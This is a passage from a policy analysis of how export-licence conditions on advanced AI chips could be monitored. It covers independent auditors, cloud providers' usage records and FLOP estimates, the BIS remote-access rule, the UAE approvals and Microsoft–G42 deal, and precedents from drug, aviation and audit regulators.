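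These gaps may not matter much for a mass-produced chip, because BIS can buy one and measure it. They would matter more for an AI model that only the recipient held. If BIS copied this arrangement for condition (b), a recipient could take its model from one auditor to another until one approved it.

Holding shipments until the certificate arrives would be worth copying. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) advises exporters to allow extra time and money for the tests and to hold every shipment until the laboratory approves it. BIS could likewise hold a recipient's next consignment until an auditor certified that the recipient had tested its latest model, though this would only work on recipients that wanted more chips.

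HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, citing Reuters, reports that chips made in Taiwan for Chinese buyers must first go to the United States for the required tests, which allows the government to collect its 25% tariff on them. A Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder whether the purpose of the requirement was to test the chips or to collect the tariff.

The January rule also requires the seller, if the buyer rents out its computing power, to verify that the buyer won't transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS permits it. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.) This is closer to a diversion condition than a safety condition, because it limits who gets the model but doesn't require anyone to make it safe.

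A laboratory testing chips in the United States can't see where a Chinese company later sends its model weights. The seller can ask the buyer, and BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of these certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". An auditor at the recipient's premises could at least examine records of who had copied the weights, though the recipient might omit a copy from those records.

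### People who can audit a model

Accountants and inspection companies are used to handling confidential records and visiting industrial sites. They could probably learn to count chips fairly quickly, but they would have to hire or subcontract specialists to judge tests for dangerous capabilities. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already test leading developers' models, usually by agreement with the developer, which decides how much access to give.

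The reliability of an auditor's opinion depends partly on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommended the limits on auditors' shareholdings, argues that auditors need secure access to information that companies don't publish. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest comes from an audit of limited length, and the highest requires continuous checks that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. The recipient in the invented example has a billion dollars' worth of chips at stake, so a monitor would want a level near the highest for condition (b). An audit firm that received only a summary of the test results could do little to check whether the summary was accurate.

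A government could begin by keeping a register of auditors. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed one for AI auditors, along with a way for the public to report their misconduct. Customers could look up an auditor in such a register, but enrolling wouldn't prove that a firm knew how to test a model. BIS would need to examine applicants, perhaps by giving them a model with a known dangerous ability and seeing whether they found it.

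The scheme may need only a few specialists. Suppose ten recipients each had a site as large as the invented one and trained six models a year above the threshold. If two specialists spent three weeks on each of the 60 models, the work would take 360 person-weeks, or about eight people working full time. If BIS wanted to assign auditors by lot, those eight would have to be divided among several firms. They would need to know about biological weapons and hacking as well as AI, and leading AI companies could often pay them more. BIS might do better to accredit ordinary firms for condition (a) and a few specialist teams for condition (b).

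The Big Four may be more useful for condition (c), on reporting incidents. They employ forensic accountants who read internal messages and interview staff to find out who knew about a fraud and when. They would need advice on whether an AI incident was serious, but they wouldn't have to learn the rest of the job from scratch.

### Auditors who report to a foreign government

Private auditors would still answer to BIS, and much of what they learned could reach the US government. Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors upload photographs and inventory records to a database that BIS manages. A country that objected to American officials learning the layout of its data centres would have nearly as much reason to object to this scheme.

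A local firm's staff would speak the language and know the business registers, and the host's courts could punish them for leaking secrets. But the firm might depend on the host government for permits and other work, so an Emirati auditor might be as reluctant as an Emirati institute to report G42 to Washington.

The local branch of an international firm might be a reasonable compromise, since its head office could take over if the host put pressure on the staff. The firm need not be American, since SGS is Swiss, Bureau Veritas is French and the TÜV companies are German in origin. BIS might resist using foreign firms. If it required auditors to have their headquarters in the United States, as it does for the laboratories that test chips bound for China, it would exclude all of these firms and every local one.

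The auditor could also send BIS less information. For condition (a), BIS needs the number of chips counted, the serial numbers of any that are missing, and a statement of whether the auditor could go where it wanted. The photographs, rack maps and customer names could stay in the host country, where a second auditor could examine them if BIS doubted the result. For condition (b), the auditor could report whether the test was adequate without sending BIS the model's answers to questions about weapons. BIS would have to trust the auditor more, which makes it more important that the recipient doesn't choose the auditor.

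Under joint accreditation, both governments would approve the firm and receive the same report on the same day. This would give the host useful information, such as the documents that Malaysia's trade minister wanted to see before accusing anyone. Requiring BIS to get the host's agreement, or at least give reasons, before removing the firm would also protect the firm. A firm that BIS could dismiss at will might hesitate to clear a company that Washington already suspected.

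The host government would also be able to remove auditors, though, and might dismiss a firm that was about to report a national champion for breaking the conditions. The two governments could agree that if either removed an auditor, chip shipments to the site would stop until a replacement had finished the audit.

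## What cloud providers can see and how they have acted as monitors

The company that runs a data centre is there every day, while an auditor might visit five times a year. The operator assigns chips to customers, watches for faults and bills them, so it already has much of the information an inspector would have to visit to collect. Its records are good evidence of how much computing a customer did, but much weaker evidence of what the customer made with it.

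### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that governments could give to companies that supply computing power. Providers could secure their data centres, and the models inside, against theft. They could record how much computing power each customer used. They could verify that customers were doing what they had declared, and they could enforce the rules by limiting or cutting off access for customers who broke them.

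Cloud providers can also enforce conditions, which goes beyond a monitor's work. They can suspend an account in minutes, while BIS generally takes years on a case.

How much a provider sees depends on what it sells. A company that rents out a building with power and cooling may never touch the servers. One that rents out servers knows which chips a customer has and for how long, but the customer controls the software. One that runs a finished model for its customers handles every question and answer, so it can check them for abuse. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had caught hacking groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea using OpenAI's models and closed their accounts.

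Suppose that the invented data centre rents out servers, which is what a company training its own large model would normally want.

### Counting the computation

A provider can estimate the size of a training run with one multiplication:

FLOP = peak rate × utilisation × seconds × chips

A chip's peak rate is the most operations it can do in a second, and utilisation is the share of that rate that the customer achieves on useful work. At 40% utilisation, the hypothetical data centre would need 58 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

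The provider knows most of this without looking at anything private. It can get the peak rate from the chipmaker's published specifications, the number of chips from its allocation records, and the time from the bill. It has to guess only the utilisation. Forty per cent is realistic, since Meta reported 38–43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s.

The provider can avoid guessing a customer's utilisation by assuming 100%, the maximum. At that rate, all 50,000 chips would need 23 days to reach 10^26 operations, so a customer who has had them for two weeks can't have reached it. A customer with 5,000 chips would need at least 231 days. A run of that size takes at least 28 million chip-hours, or about 69 million at 40% utilisation. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run at 40% utilisation would cost about $139 million, which a provider is unlikely to overlook.

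An H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and some developers, including China's DeepSeek, have trained large models partly in 8 bits. A cautious provider would therefore flag any customer who passed 14 million chip-hours. Some of these flags would be false alarms, because a customer who used that many hours in the ordinary way would have done only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. But there can't be many customers with a $28 million bill, and the provider could ask each of them what they were doing.

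| Record | What the provider learns | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip allocation | Which chips each customer had, and when | What the chips calculated |
| Billing | Chip-hours, and who paid | Whether the payer is a front for somebody else |
| Power use | Whether the chips were busy or idle | Whether the work was useful |
| Network traffic | Whether the chips worked as one group, and how much data came and went | What the data contained, if the customer encrypted it |
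| Customer's declaration | The stated purpose | Whether it is true |

In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It still hadn't finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

### Telling training from other work

A customer could use 69 million chip-hours running a popular chatbot without training anything. To distinguish training from serving users, a provider can look at patterns of chip activity. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate in step and then exchange results, repeating this for weeks. Chips that serve users mostly work in small independent groups and are busier when people are awake.

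A monitor reading a data center's power meter second by second would almost certainly notice the swings caused by large-scale AI training. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Esha Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that a chip draws much more power while calculating than while exchanging results. When tens of thousands of chips switch between the two at the same time, the site's power use swings so much that it could damage the electricity grid.

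The paper is about how to remove these power swings. An operator can give the chips dummy calculations during the pauses, use the chips' power-smoothing features, or install batteries. Honest operators have good reason to do these things, but they would also hide a training run from anyone relying on the meter. Readings from individual servers would still show the swings if the operator used batteries, but dummy calculations could disguise them there too.

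Researchers have also tried to identify workloads from the chips' own activity readings. In 2022, a group at MIT published a set of labelled examples for testing such methods. The people who ran those jobs had no reason to hide what they were doing, so good results on this data are weak evidence that a method would catch a customer who does. Such a customer could vary the pace of its training or mix it with other work, which would waste some computing time but possibly not enough to deter it.

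Newer training methods make the distinction between training a model and serving users less clear, even for honest customers. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training generating answers for a program to score, just as it generates answers when serving users.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, therefore proposes several overlapping checks instead of relying on any single sign. These include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protected whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warned that many of the technical parts still had to be built and tested against people trying to defeat them. For now, a provider's guess about a workload is a good reason to question the customer, but probably too weak to justify a penalty.

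### Tests, uses and split training runs

A provider that spots a training run of 10^26 FLOP still doesn't know whether the customer tested the model, as condition (b) of the invented licence requires, because testing uses too little computing to stand out. Suppose the model has 500 billion parameters and needs about 10^12 operations to produce each token, or piece of a word. A generous test might ask 10,000 dangerous questions 100 times each and get 1,000 tokens per answer. Those billion tokens would take 10^21 FLOP, or 0.001% of the training run. The invented data centre could do this in under a minute at full capacity, and the work would look like any other use of the model.

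The customer could also test the model on its own machines, or download it and release it from another country. The provider might notice a very large file leaving the site, but it wouldn't know whether the transfer was a release, a backup or a theft.

Training split between two providers is harder to deal with, since each sees only 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Running both halves at once over an ordinary internet connection would be slow, but the customer could instead finish the first half, move the model and continue with the second provider. Someone, such as BIS, the host government or a neutral office, would have to add up the figures from every provider and know when two customers with different names have the same owner.

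For condition (c), on reporting serious incidents, the provider may hold complaints from victims who traced an attack to its network. If the provider forwarded a complaint to the customer on 1 March, the customer would struggle to argue that it knew nothing until 20 March. But the provider would learn nothing about an incident that stayed inside the customer's systems.

### The threshold in the November 2026 rule

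BIS has now given data-centre operators a large monitoring job, though it concerns who their customers are. Its rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

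BIS measures chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 16,000. The National Law Review uses a more exact 15,832, which puts the limit at 758 H100s, or four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 system.

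In the hypothetical data centre, the rule would apply once Chinese companies had about 1.5% of the chips. At 40% utilisation, 758 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers customers far smaller than any that condition (b) would affect. TPP also measures only how fast the chips are, not how long the customer keeps them. To find out whether a customer had trained a large model, a monitor would have to multiply TPP by time, which the rule doesn't require anyone to do.

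An operator can't get around the limit by spreading a Chinese customer across several of its buildings, because BIS adds up the computing at "linked data centers". According to the National Law Review, these include sites with only a digital link. It is less clear what happens if the customer rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies, each of which could truthfully report that it was under the limit.

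The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. A Chinese company that can't rent 800 H100s in Malaysia might therefore be able to rent them in Virginia.

### Checks on the customer's customers

Under the rule, BIS expects a chip supplier to find out from the data centre's KYC checks whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first.

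A data centre has a strong reason to answer its chip supplier's questions, because the supplier controls its next delivery. Having the supplier ask also saves BIS some work. But the data centre chooses what form the evidence about customers takes, and a supplier that wants to make the sale may not ask many difficult questions.

The checks continue after delivery because the rule treats a change of customers as an in-country transfer. According to the National Law Review (2026), anyone supplying chips without a licence must warn the recipient that it needs BIS's permission before it starts serving Chinese companies above the limit.

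The supplier may even have to look beyond the data centre's direct customers. Holland & Knight point out that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. Suppose a French company rents most of the invented data centre, trains a model there and licenses it to a Chinese bank. The chip supplier is expected to find out about the bank, but doesn't have to check whether the model is safe.

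One exception does depend on what the computing is for. Chinese companies can use any amount of it without a licence for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks products for an online shop, if the supplier files a report with BIS. The system mustn't generate text, images, software or other new content. Somebody therefore has to tell a recommender from a chatbot, which is the same problem of classifying workloads. The report must state the customer, the amount of TPP and the checks performed, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten also warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exception, because it says operators serving recommenders need a licence after 90 days.

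Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. For these exempt shipments, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the companies involved, their parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The report does not cover AI models. An American cloud company in Malaysia avoids the licence for the destination, but WilmerHale note that it gets no exception from the rule on Chinese customers.

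This paperwork could still be useful for a safety condition. Katten advises operators to ask customers what they will use the computing for, including any model training, to track the computing given to each group of related customers across linked sites, and to write audit, suspension and termination rights into contracts. An operator that followed this advice would have most of what it needs to report large training runs. It would also have to add the number of hours and send the total to someone.

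### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS earlier advised that selling computing power was not an export, but it now argues that it is regulating the use of a chip that was always subject to American law. This argument has some precedent, since export law has long controlled what people do with certain goods after delivery. The objection is that it stretches the word "transfer" to apply it to a data centre accepting a new customer, because every chip stays in the same place and under the same ownership.

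The weakest part of the rule may be its deadline for existing arrangements. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions". WilmerHale point out that BIS hasn't identified which prohibition those licences would lift. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which the lawyers read as a sign of disagreement within the government.

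BIS also claims that some past arrangements were illegal from the start. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company based in China. BIS now says this requirement always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company used more than half of the data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Companies that broke the rule as BIS now reads it "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

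That could make operators worse monitors. If an operator kept careful records of its Chinese customers in 2025, when BIS's own advice suggested that renting out computing was allowed, BIS could now use those records against it. Other operators may keep only the records the law requires. A government that wanted honest usage reports would benefit from promising not to punish operators for reporting activity that was lawful under its published advice at the time.

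A safety condition would probably be easier to defend if BIS put it in the licence before export. BIS has clear power to attach conditions to licences, whatever a court eventually decides about cloud services, and the recipient would have accepted the condition before spending any money. A new duty on operators who already have their chips would face the same objections as the November rule.

### Approved companies in the Emirates

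The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms, most of which date from July. The BIS rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets approved bodies there receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Everyone else in the country needs one, but BIS will presume that it should approve their applications, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

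The approved bodies fall into these groups:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces. State-owned companies and contractors don't qualify automatically.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, whose temporary approval runs until 6 April 2027.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Other companies can apply, and BIS will consider their "compliance capabilities and track record" along with American security and foreign policy. The July rule doesn't mention testing models. An approved company is still subject to the limit on serving Chinese companies, so it has to watch its customers.

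Several companies on the list sell cloud computing and also receive the chips. BIS has in effect chosen to trust the operator instead of checking each shipment. This makes a safety condition awkward to impose, because these companies need no licence to which BIS could attach it. BIS could instead write the condition into a company's entry on the list and remove the company for breaking it, much as it could have done under the old validated-end-user scheme.

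### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft had vouched for G42 before BIS approved it. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed a binding "assurance agreement", worked out with the American and Emirati governments, in which they promised to develop and deploy AI securely and responsibly.

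Microsoft's agreement with the Emirati AI company G42 has come closest so far to making a cloud provider the monitor of a recipient's conduct. According to Reuters, which interviewed Microsoft president Brad Smith, the safeguards included know-your-customer checks and a ban on Chinese companies using the service to train models. Microsoft said it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce the agreement through arbitration in London. Washington would therefore not have to rely on Emirati courts, but it would have to rely on Microsoft to bring a case.

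Microsoft and G42 described the agreement but didn't publish it, so it isn't clear what "responsible" development requires or whether anyone checks compliance. The details that have emerged concern security and customers. There is no public evidence that Microsoft has examined a G42 model under the agreement or fined G42.

Smith wrote in November 2025 that Microsoft had brought chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s into the country under licences from the Biden administration, and had permission from the Trump administration for the equivalent of 60,400 more. He said Microsoft had done substantial work to meet the licences' security conditions.

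The same month, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips directly, up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 said it would keep them under what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls on who can enter, log in and use the chips. G42 is the main source for how well these controls work. The CSIS researchers who toured one of its data centres a year earlier did not confirm what they heard there about security.

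G42 has also promised, in its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* of February 2025, to check whether its most capable models could help with biological attacks or hacking, and to strengthen its safeguards if they could. The framework provides for a board to oversee this and for reviews by people inside and outside the company. These commitments are quite close to condition (b), and a licence could require G42 to keep them. At present, G42 can change the framework, which it wrote itself. It also decides when a model has crossed one of the framework's limits, and it does not have to tell anyone outside the company if it skips a test.

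The United Arab Emirates has working data centres and a working system of licences and approvals, but no outside body is known to have checked the written promises about safety.

### What Microsoft learned about an Israeli customer

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military give a better idea of what a provider learns on its own about a customer. On 15 May 2025, after complaints from staff and the public, Microsoft published the result of a review. With help from an outside firm, it had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. The company added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

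On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, because its terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

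Microsoft said it hadn't read any of the customer's data. It had looked at its own accounts, documents and messages, and the evidence included the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. So the billing records contained signs of the surveillance, but Microsoft didn't recognise them until journalists explained what to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft couldn't get because of its privacy commitments.

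A monitor relying on usage records would have the same trouble with condition (b). The records might confirm an engineer's tip that the recipient had trained a secret model in the spring, but without the tip the monitor would be much less likely to discover the training. A government that uses cloud providers as monitors should therefore give employees of both the recipient and the provider a safe way to report what they know.

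The inquiry was also slow, taking 50 days from the first news report to Smith's announcement. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the story. A customer could move a dangerous model much faster, because even a very large model takes up only a few terabytes.

Microsoft acted against an important customer, which counts against the idea that a provider will always protect its sales. But it acted after protests by its staff and embarrassing press coverage. A recipient that quietly failed to test a model would cause much less outrage.

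### A monitor that sends the bill

At $2 per chip-hour, the 50,000 chips would bring in about $876 million a year if customers rented them all the time. An auditor might earn $300,000 from the same site, and the Gujarat pollution auditors lied for a few hundred dollars. If one customer rents most of the chips, the provider has nearly three thousand times as much to lose by offending that customer as the auditor does.

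The provider also has more to lose by lying. BIS could stop its supply of chips, and an American provider could face large fines. But large penalties make a business take monitoring seriously only if it expects the government to check its work. Banks are in a similar position, since the law makes them check their customers and report suspicious payments, and they report a great many. Yet in October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after leaving most of its transactions without automatic monitoring for years while criminals laundered money through it.

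A provider can have several interests in a customer at once, as Microsoft does with G42. It sells to G42, owns part of it, had a seat on its board and needed American licences for its own chips in the same country. Reporting a serious breach by G42 would have reduced the value of Microsoft's investment and perhaps endangered those licences. Keeping quiet could have endangered them even more if BIS found out. It is hard to say which risk would have mattered more to Microsoft.

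Providers might also make false reports. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop models as well as renting out chips, so some of their customers are competitors. A provider that has to monitor training runs learns when a rival is about to finish a large model, and could delay it by raising doubts about the rival's paperwork. The government could require providers to keep their monitoring staff separate from the people who build and sell their models. It could also limit the reports to a few facts, such as the customer, the estimated FLOP and the dates, to leave little room for insinuation.

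Monitoring is least independent when the recipient trains its own models in its own data centre, as G42 could with the chips it may now buy directly. With no outside provider, the "cloud provider's report" is the recipient reporting on itself. Accredited auditors could check its records, and so could anyone with figures from a company it doesn't control, such as its electricity supplier. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 6,250 servers in the hypothetical data centre could draw about 64 megawatts, or about 89,000 megawatt-hours over a 58-day run. If the supplier had delivered that much electricity and the recipient's logs showed the chips half idle, the recipient would have to explain the difference. It could still say that it had been serving users, and the electricity bill wouldn't disprove that.

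Splitting ownership from operation would help with monitoring, because an operator that doesn't own the building can at least keep its own records, separate from the owner's. In the Stargate UAE project, which the partners announced in May 2025, G42 is building the data centre while OpenAI and Oracle operate it. But OpenAI would also be using the chips for its own models, so BIS would still need somebody else to monitor OpenAI.

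### American companies on foreign soil

A host country that won't admit American inspectors may be willing to admit an American cloud company. The company brings investment, and its engineers can come to fix servers without any foreign official entering the building.

But the company is subject to American law as well as the host country's. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a proper legal order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without France's agreement. He said he couldn't, but added that this had never happened.

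If a recipient keeps a model and its test results on an American company's servers, the host government may worry that US authorities could get both through a court order, and that it might never find out. The recipient can reduce this risk by encrypting the data and keeping the keys, but then a provider that was supposed to check the data couldn't read it.

A foreign provider's power to cut off services may worry a host country even more. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services, including email, to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, to comply with European Union sanctions that India doesn't recognise. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. If chip licences required cloud providers to enforce safety conditions, a country that depended on one provider could lose the use of its main AI data centre in the same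 way.

A local provider would worry the host less. It would still be subject to the November rule, but its staff and records would be under local law. BIS would have less power over it, and it might be slow to report an important local customer.

The information providers report can be fairly harmless. Suppose every provider, local or American, had to send a notice when a customer passed 5 × 10^25 FLOP, halfway to the threshold in condition (b). The notice would give the customer's name, the date and the estimated total. In the hypothetical data centre, it would arrive about 29 days before a full-scale run could finish, leaving time for a qualified person to ask what tests the recipient was planning. If the host government received the notice at the same time, it would know as much about the run as the US government did.

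## Recognition of foreign regulators in medicines, aviation and company audits

A cloud provider's notice about a large training run is useful only if someone qualified follows it up. If the host country's AI safety institute follows up, no foreign official has to enter the data centre or see the model. The exporting government then has to decide how much to trust the institute. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and company accounts have made the same decision about one another for decades.

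### How one authority comes to rely on another

Mutual recognition normally takes four steps:

1. The two authorities compare their written rules, to see whether both demand roughly the same things of companies.
2. Each examines the other's competence, including its staff, legal powers, funding and past inspections. Assessors often go along on an inspection to watch.
3. Each accepts the other's findings on agreed subjects instead of repeating the work.
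4. Each keeps the right to check for itself, and to suspend or leave the arrangement.

For condition (b) of the invented licence, BIS would examine the institute before the first shipment. The institute would then review each of the recipient's model tests and send its finding to BIS, which would normally accept it.

Recognition doesn't have to be mutual. The United States could rely on a Malaysian institute without letting Malaysians inspect American AI companies. Offering to allow such inspections would still make the deal easier to accept, as the American offer to open civilian nuclear plants to inspection did in 1967.

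### Twenty-one years for medicine factories

Drug regulators inspect factories as well as medicines, because a sample of good pills doesn't prove that the next batch will be good. The rules they apply, known as good manufacturing practice, cover areas such as hygiene, equipment and records.

In May 1998 the United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement covering these inspections. It gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts three years to decide whether their systems were equivalent. Most of this work was unfinished when the three years ended, and the part of the agreement on medicines never took full effect.

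Equivalence was a demanding test because two legal systems differ in many details. The FDA also had to judge a separate inspectorate in every EU member state. Under a 2012 US law, the FDA only had to find that a foreign authority could carry out inspections that met American requirements. From 2014, FDA staff watched European auditors examine the national inspectorates, and in 2017 the two sides revised their agreement to rely on this kind of assessment.

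The EU had only one agency to assess. The European Commission confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA was competent to carry out inspections, and European regulators could rely on them from 1 November, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Two additional countries to benefit from EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections*. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that the FDA needed five years to assess all 28 member states. By June 2019, only Germany and Slovakia were still awaiting FDA recognition, according to RAPS's *US-EU Mutual Recognition Pact Adds Luxembourg, Netherlands*. Germany followed on 27 June and Slovakia on 11 July, when the agreement took full effect.

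That is between five and six countries a year. The FDA could read decades of records from these inspectorates, far more than a new AI safety institute would have.

One of the main benefits of the US-EU agreement on inspections was that companies could stop retesting American-made medicines on arrival in Europe, but they could do so only after the last country joined, as Brennan (2019) reports in *US and EU Fully Implement Mutual Agreement on GMP Inspections*.

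The agreement covers factory inspections for certain human medicines, but each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve. The FDA can also still inspect European factories in exceptional cases, such as before it approves a drug, according to GMP Compliance's *EU-FDA MRA*. An exporting government could similarly accept an institute's account of a model test but decide for itself whether to grant the next chip licence.

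Trade politics may have helped finish the work. Wired-Gov's *EU-U.S. trade talks* (2019) presents Slovakia's recognition as part of what Presidents Trump and Juncker promised each other in July 2018. A government eager to sell chips might likewise press its assessors to finish, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the assessors had lowered their standards to do so.

### Rating other countries' aviation authorities

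The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates its foreign counterparts without asking to be rated in return. It checks whether a country's aviation authority meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Authorities that meet the standards get Category 1, as FAA (2022) explained when it restored Malaysia's rating, and the others get Category 2. The rating applies to the authority, so it is weak evidence about any one airline.

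The FAA withdrew Thailand's Category 1 rating in 2015, partly because the country's aviation authority had too few technical officers. Thai airlines could no longer start or expand services to the United States, even by selling seats on a partner's flights, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). The FAA restored the rating in April 2025. Its final reassessment began in November 2024 and produced 36 findings for Thailand to correct, according to the aviation research firm CAPA.

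Mexico regained the FAA's highest safety status faster, about 28 months after losing it in May 2021. The FAA repeatedly sent experts to help, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). The agency was therefore partly assessing work it had helped with. This conflict of interest is mild because the ICAO standards are public and the FAA has little to gain from unsafe Mexican planes in American skies.

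A downgrade is a useful penalty because the FAA doesn't have to prove that a particular flight is dangerous, and airlines that can't add routes have a strong reason to press their government to hire more inspectors. For chips, the equivalent would be freezing new shipments to a country whose institute had lost its experts, while leaving the installed chips running. This would be unfair to careful recipients in that country, just as the 60-day deadlines for end-use checks are unfair to companies whose governments ignore BIS.

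A country can also keep a good technical rating when political relations are bad. China was in Category 1 in the FAA's April 2025 list, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, while the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips.

### Europe and the Boeing 737 MAX

Recognition can break down between close allies too. Under an agreement in force since May 2011, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gradually reduced its checks of aircraft that the FAA had certified. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

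The FAA left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. According to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency set to re-certify 737 MAX*, EASA left much of the work to the FAA and did not itself review some parts it considered critical to safety. European passengers therefore relied partly on checks by Boeing's own staff.

EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. City AM's *Boeing 737 Max* reports that EASA later set four conditions for letting the aircraft fly again, including a broader independent review of the design and a refusal to delegate the decision to the FAA. EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA.

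That month EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency had "stopped this trend" towards less involvement and would do more of its own reviews of American projects, according to AIN (2021). The National adds that the change would also apply to planes from Canada and Brazil. Travel Weekly reports that Ky warned of certification delays but said Boeing and the FAA were now being fully transparent. These were statements of intent, so they are weak evidence of how much extra checking EASA later did.

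Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA would probably have passed most tests a foreign assessor could set. It had public standards, experienced staff and a long record of penalising airlines. But it failed in overseeing an important product of the country's biggest aircraft manufacturer. An Emirati institute examining G42 would face a similar conflict of interest and would lack the FAA's long enforcement record.

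EASA's response is worth copying. It kept the agreement but did more of the work itself, and a threat to do that is more believable than a threat to refuse all American aircraft.

### A sliding scale for company audits

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including firms based abroad. A foreign firm can ask the board to use the work of the regulator in the firm's own country. Under its rules, the board decides how much to rely on that work before it inspects the firm. PCAOB (2007) calls this a "sliding scale", in which the board does less itself when the foreign system is more independent and rigorous.

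Under the board's Rule 4012, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published in its *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule 3101, Certain Terms Used in Auditing*, the board considers:

- whether the foreign system is adequate and has integrity
- whether it is independent of the accounting profession
- who pays for it
- how open it is about its work
- how it has performed in the past.

Most of these questions would work for assessing an AI safety institute, with "AI companies" in place of "the accounting profession". An assessor would also have to ask whether the institute is independent of the government, because it may belong to the ministry that is promoting the country's AI industry.

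In 2007 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, proposed going as far as "full reliance" on some foreign regulators, who would do the fieldwork alone and send it a report on each firm. One board member worried that foreign standards of independence didn't match what Congress had intended, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. By 2012 the board had cooperative arrangements with 16 jurisdictions, including Germany, Japan and Singapore. InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections* described joint inspections as still an important part of such arrangements, and American inspectors often went along even in allied countries with well-established regulators.

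### Getting audit inspectors into China

In China, by contrast, the authorities kept the PCAOB from inspecting accounting firms for years, even though the firms' clients were raising money from American investors. The board had nothing it could rely on in place of its own inspections.

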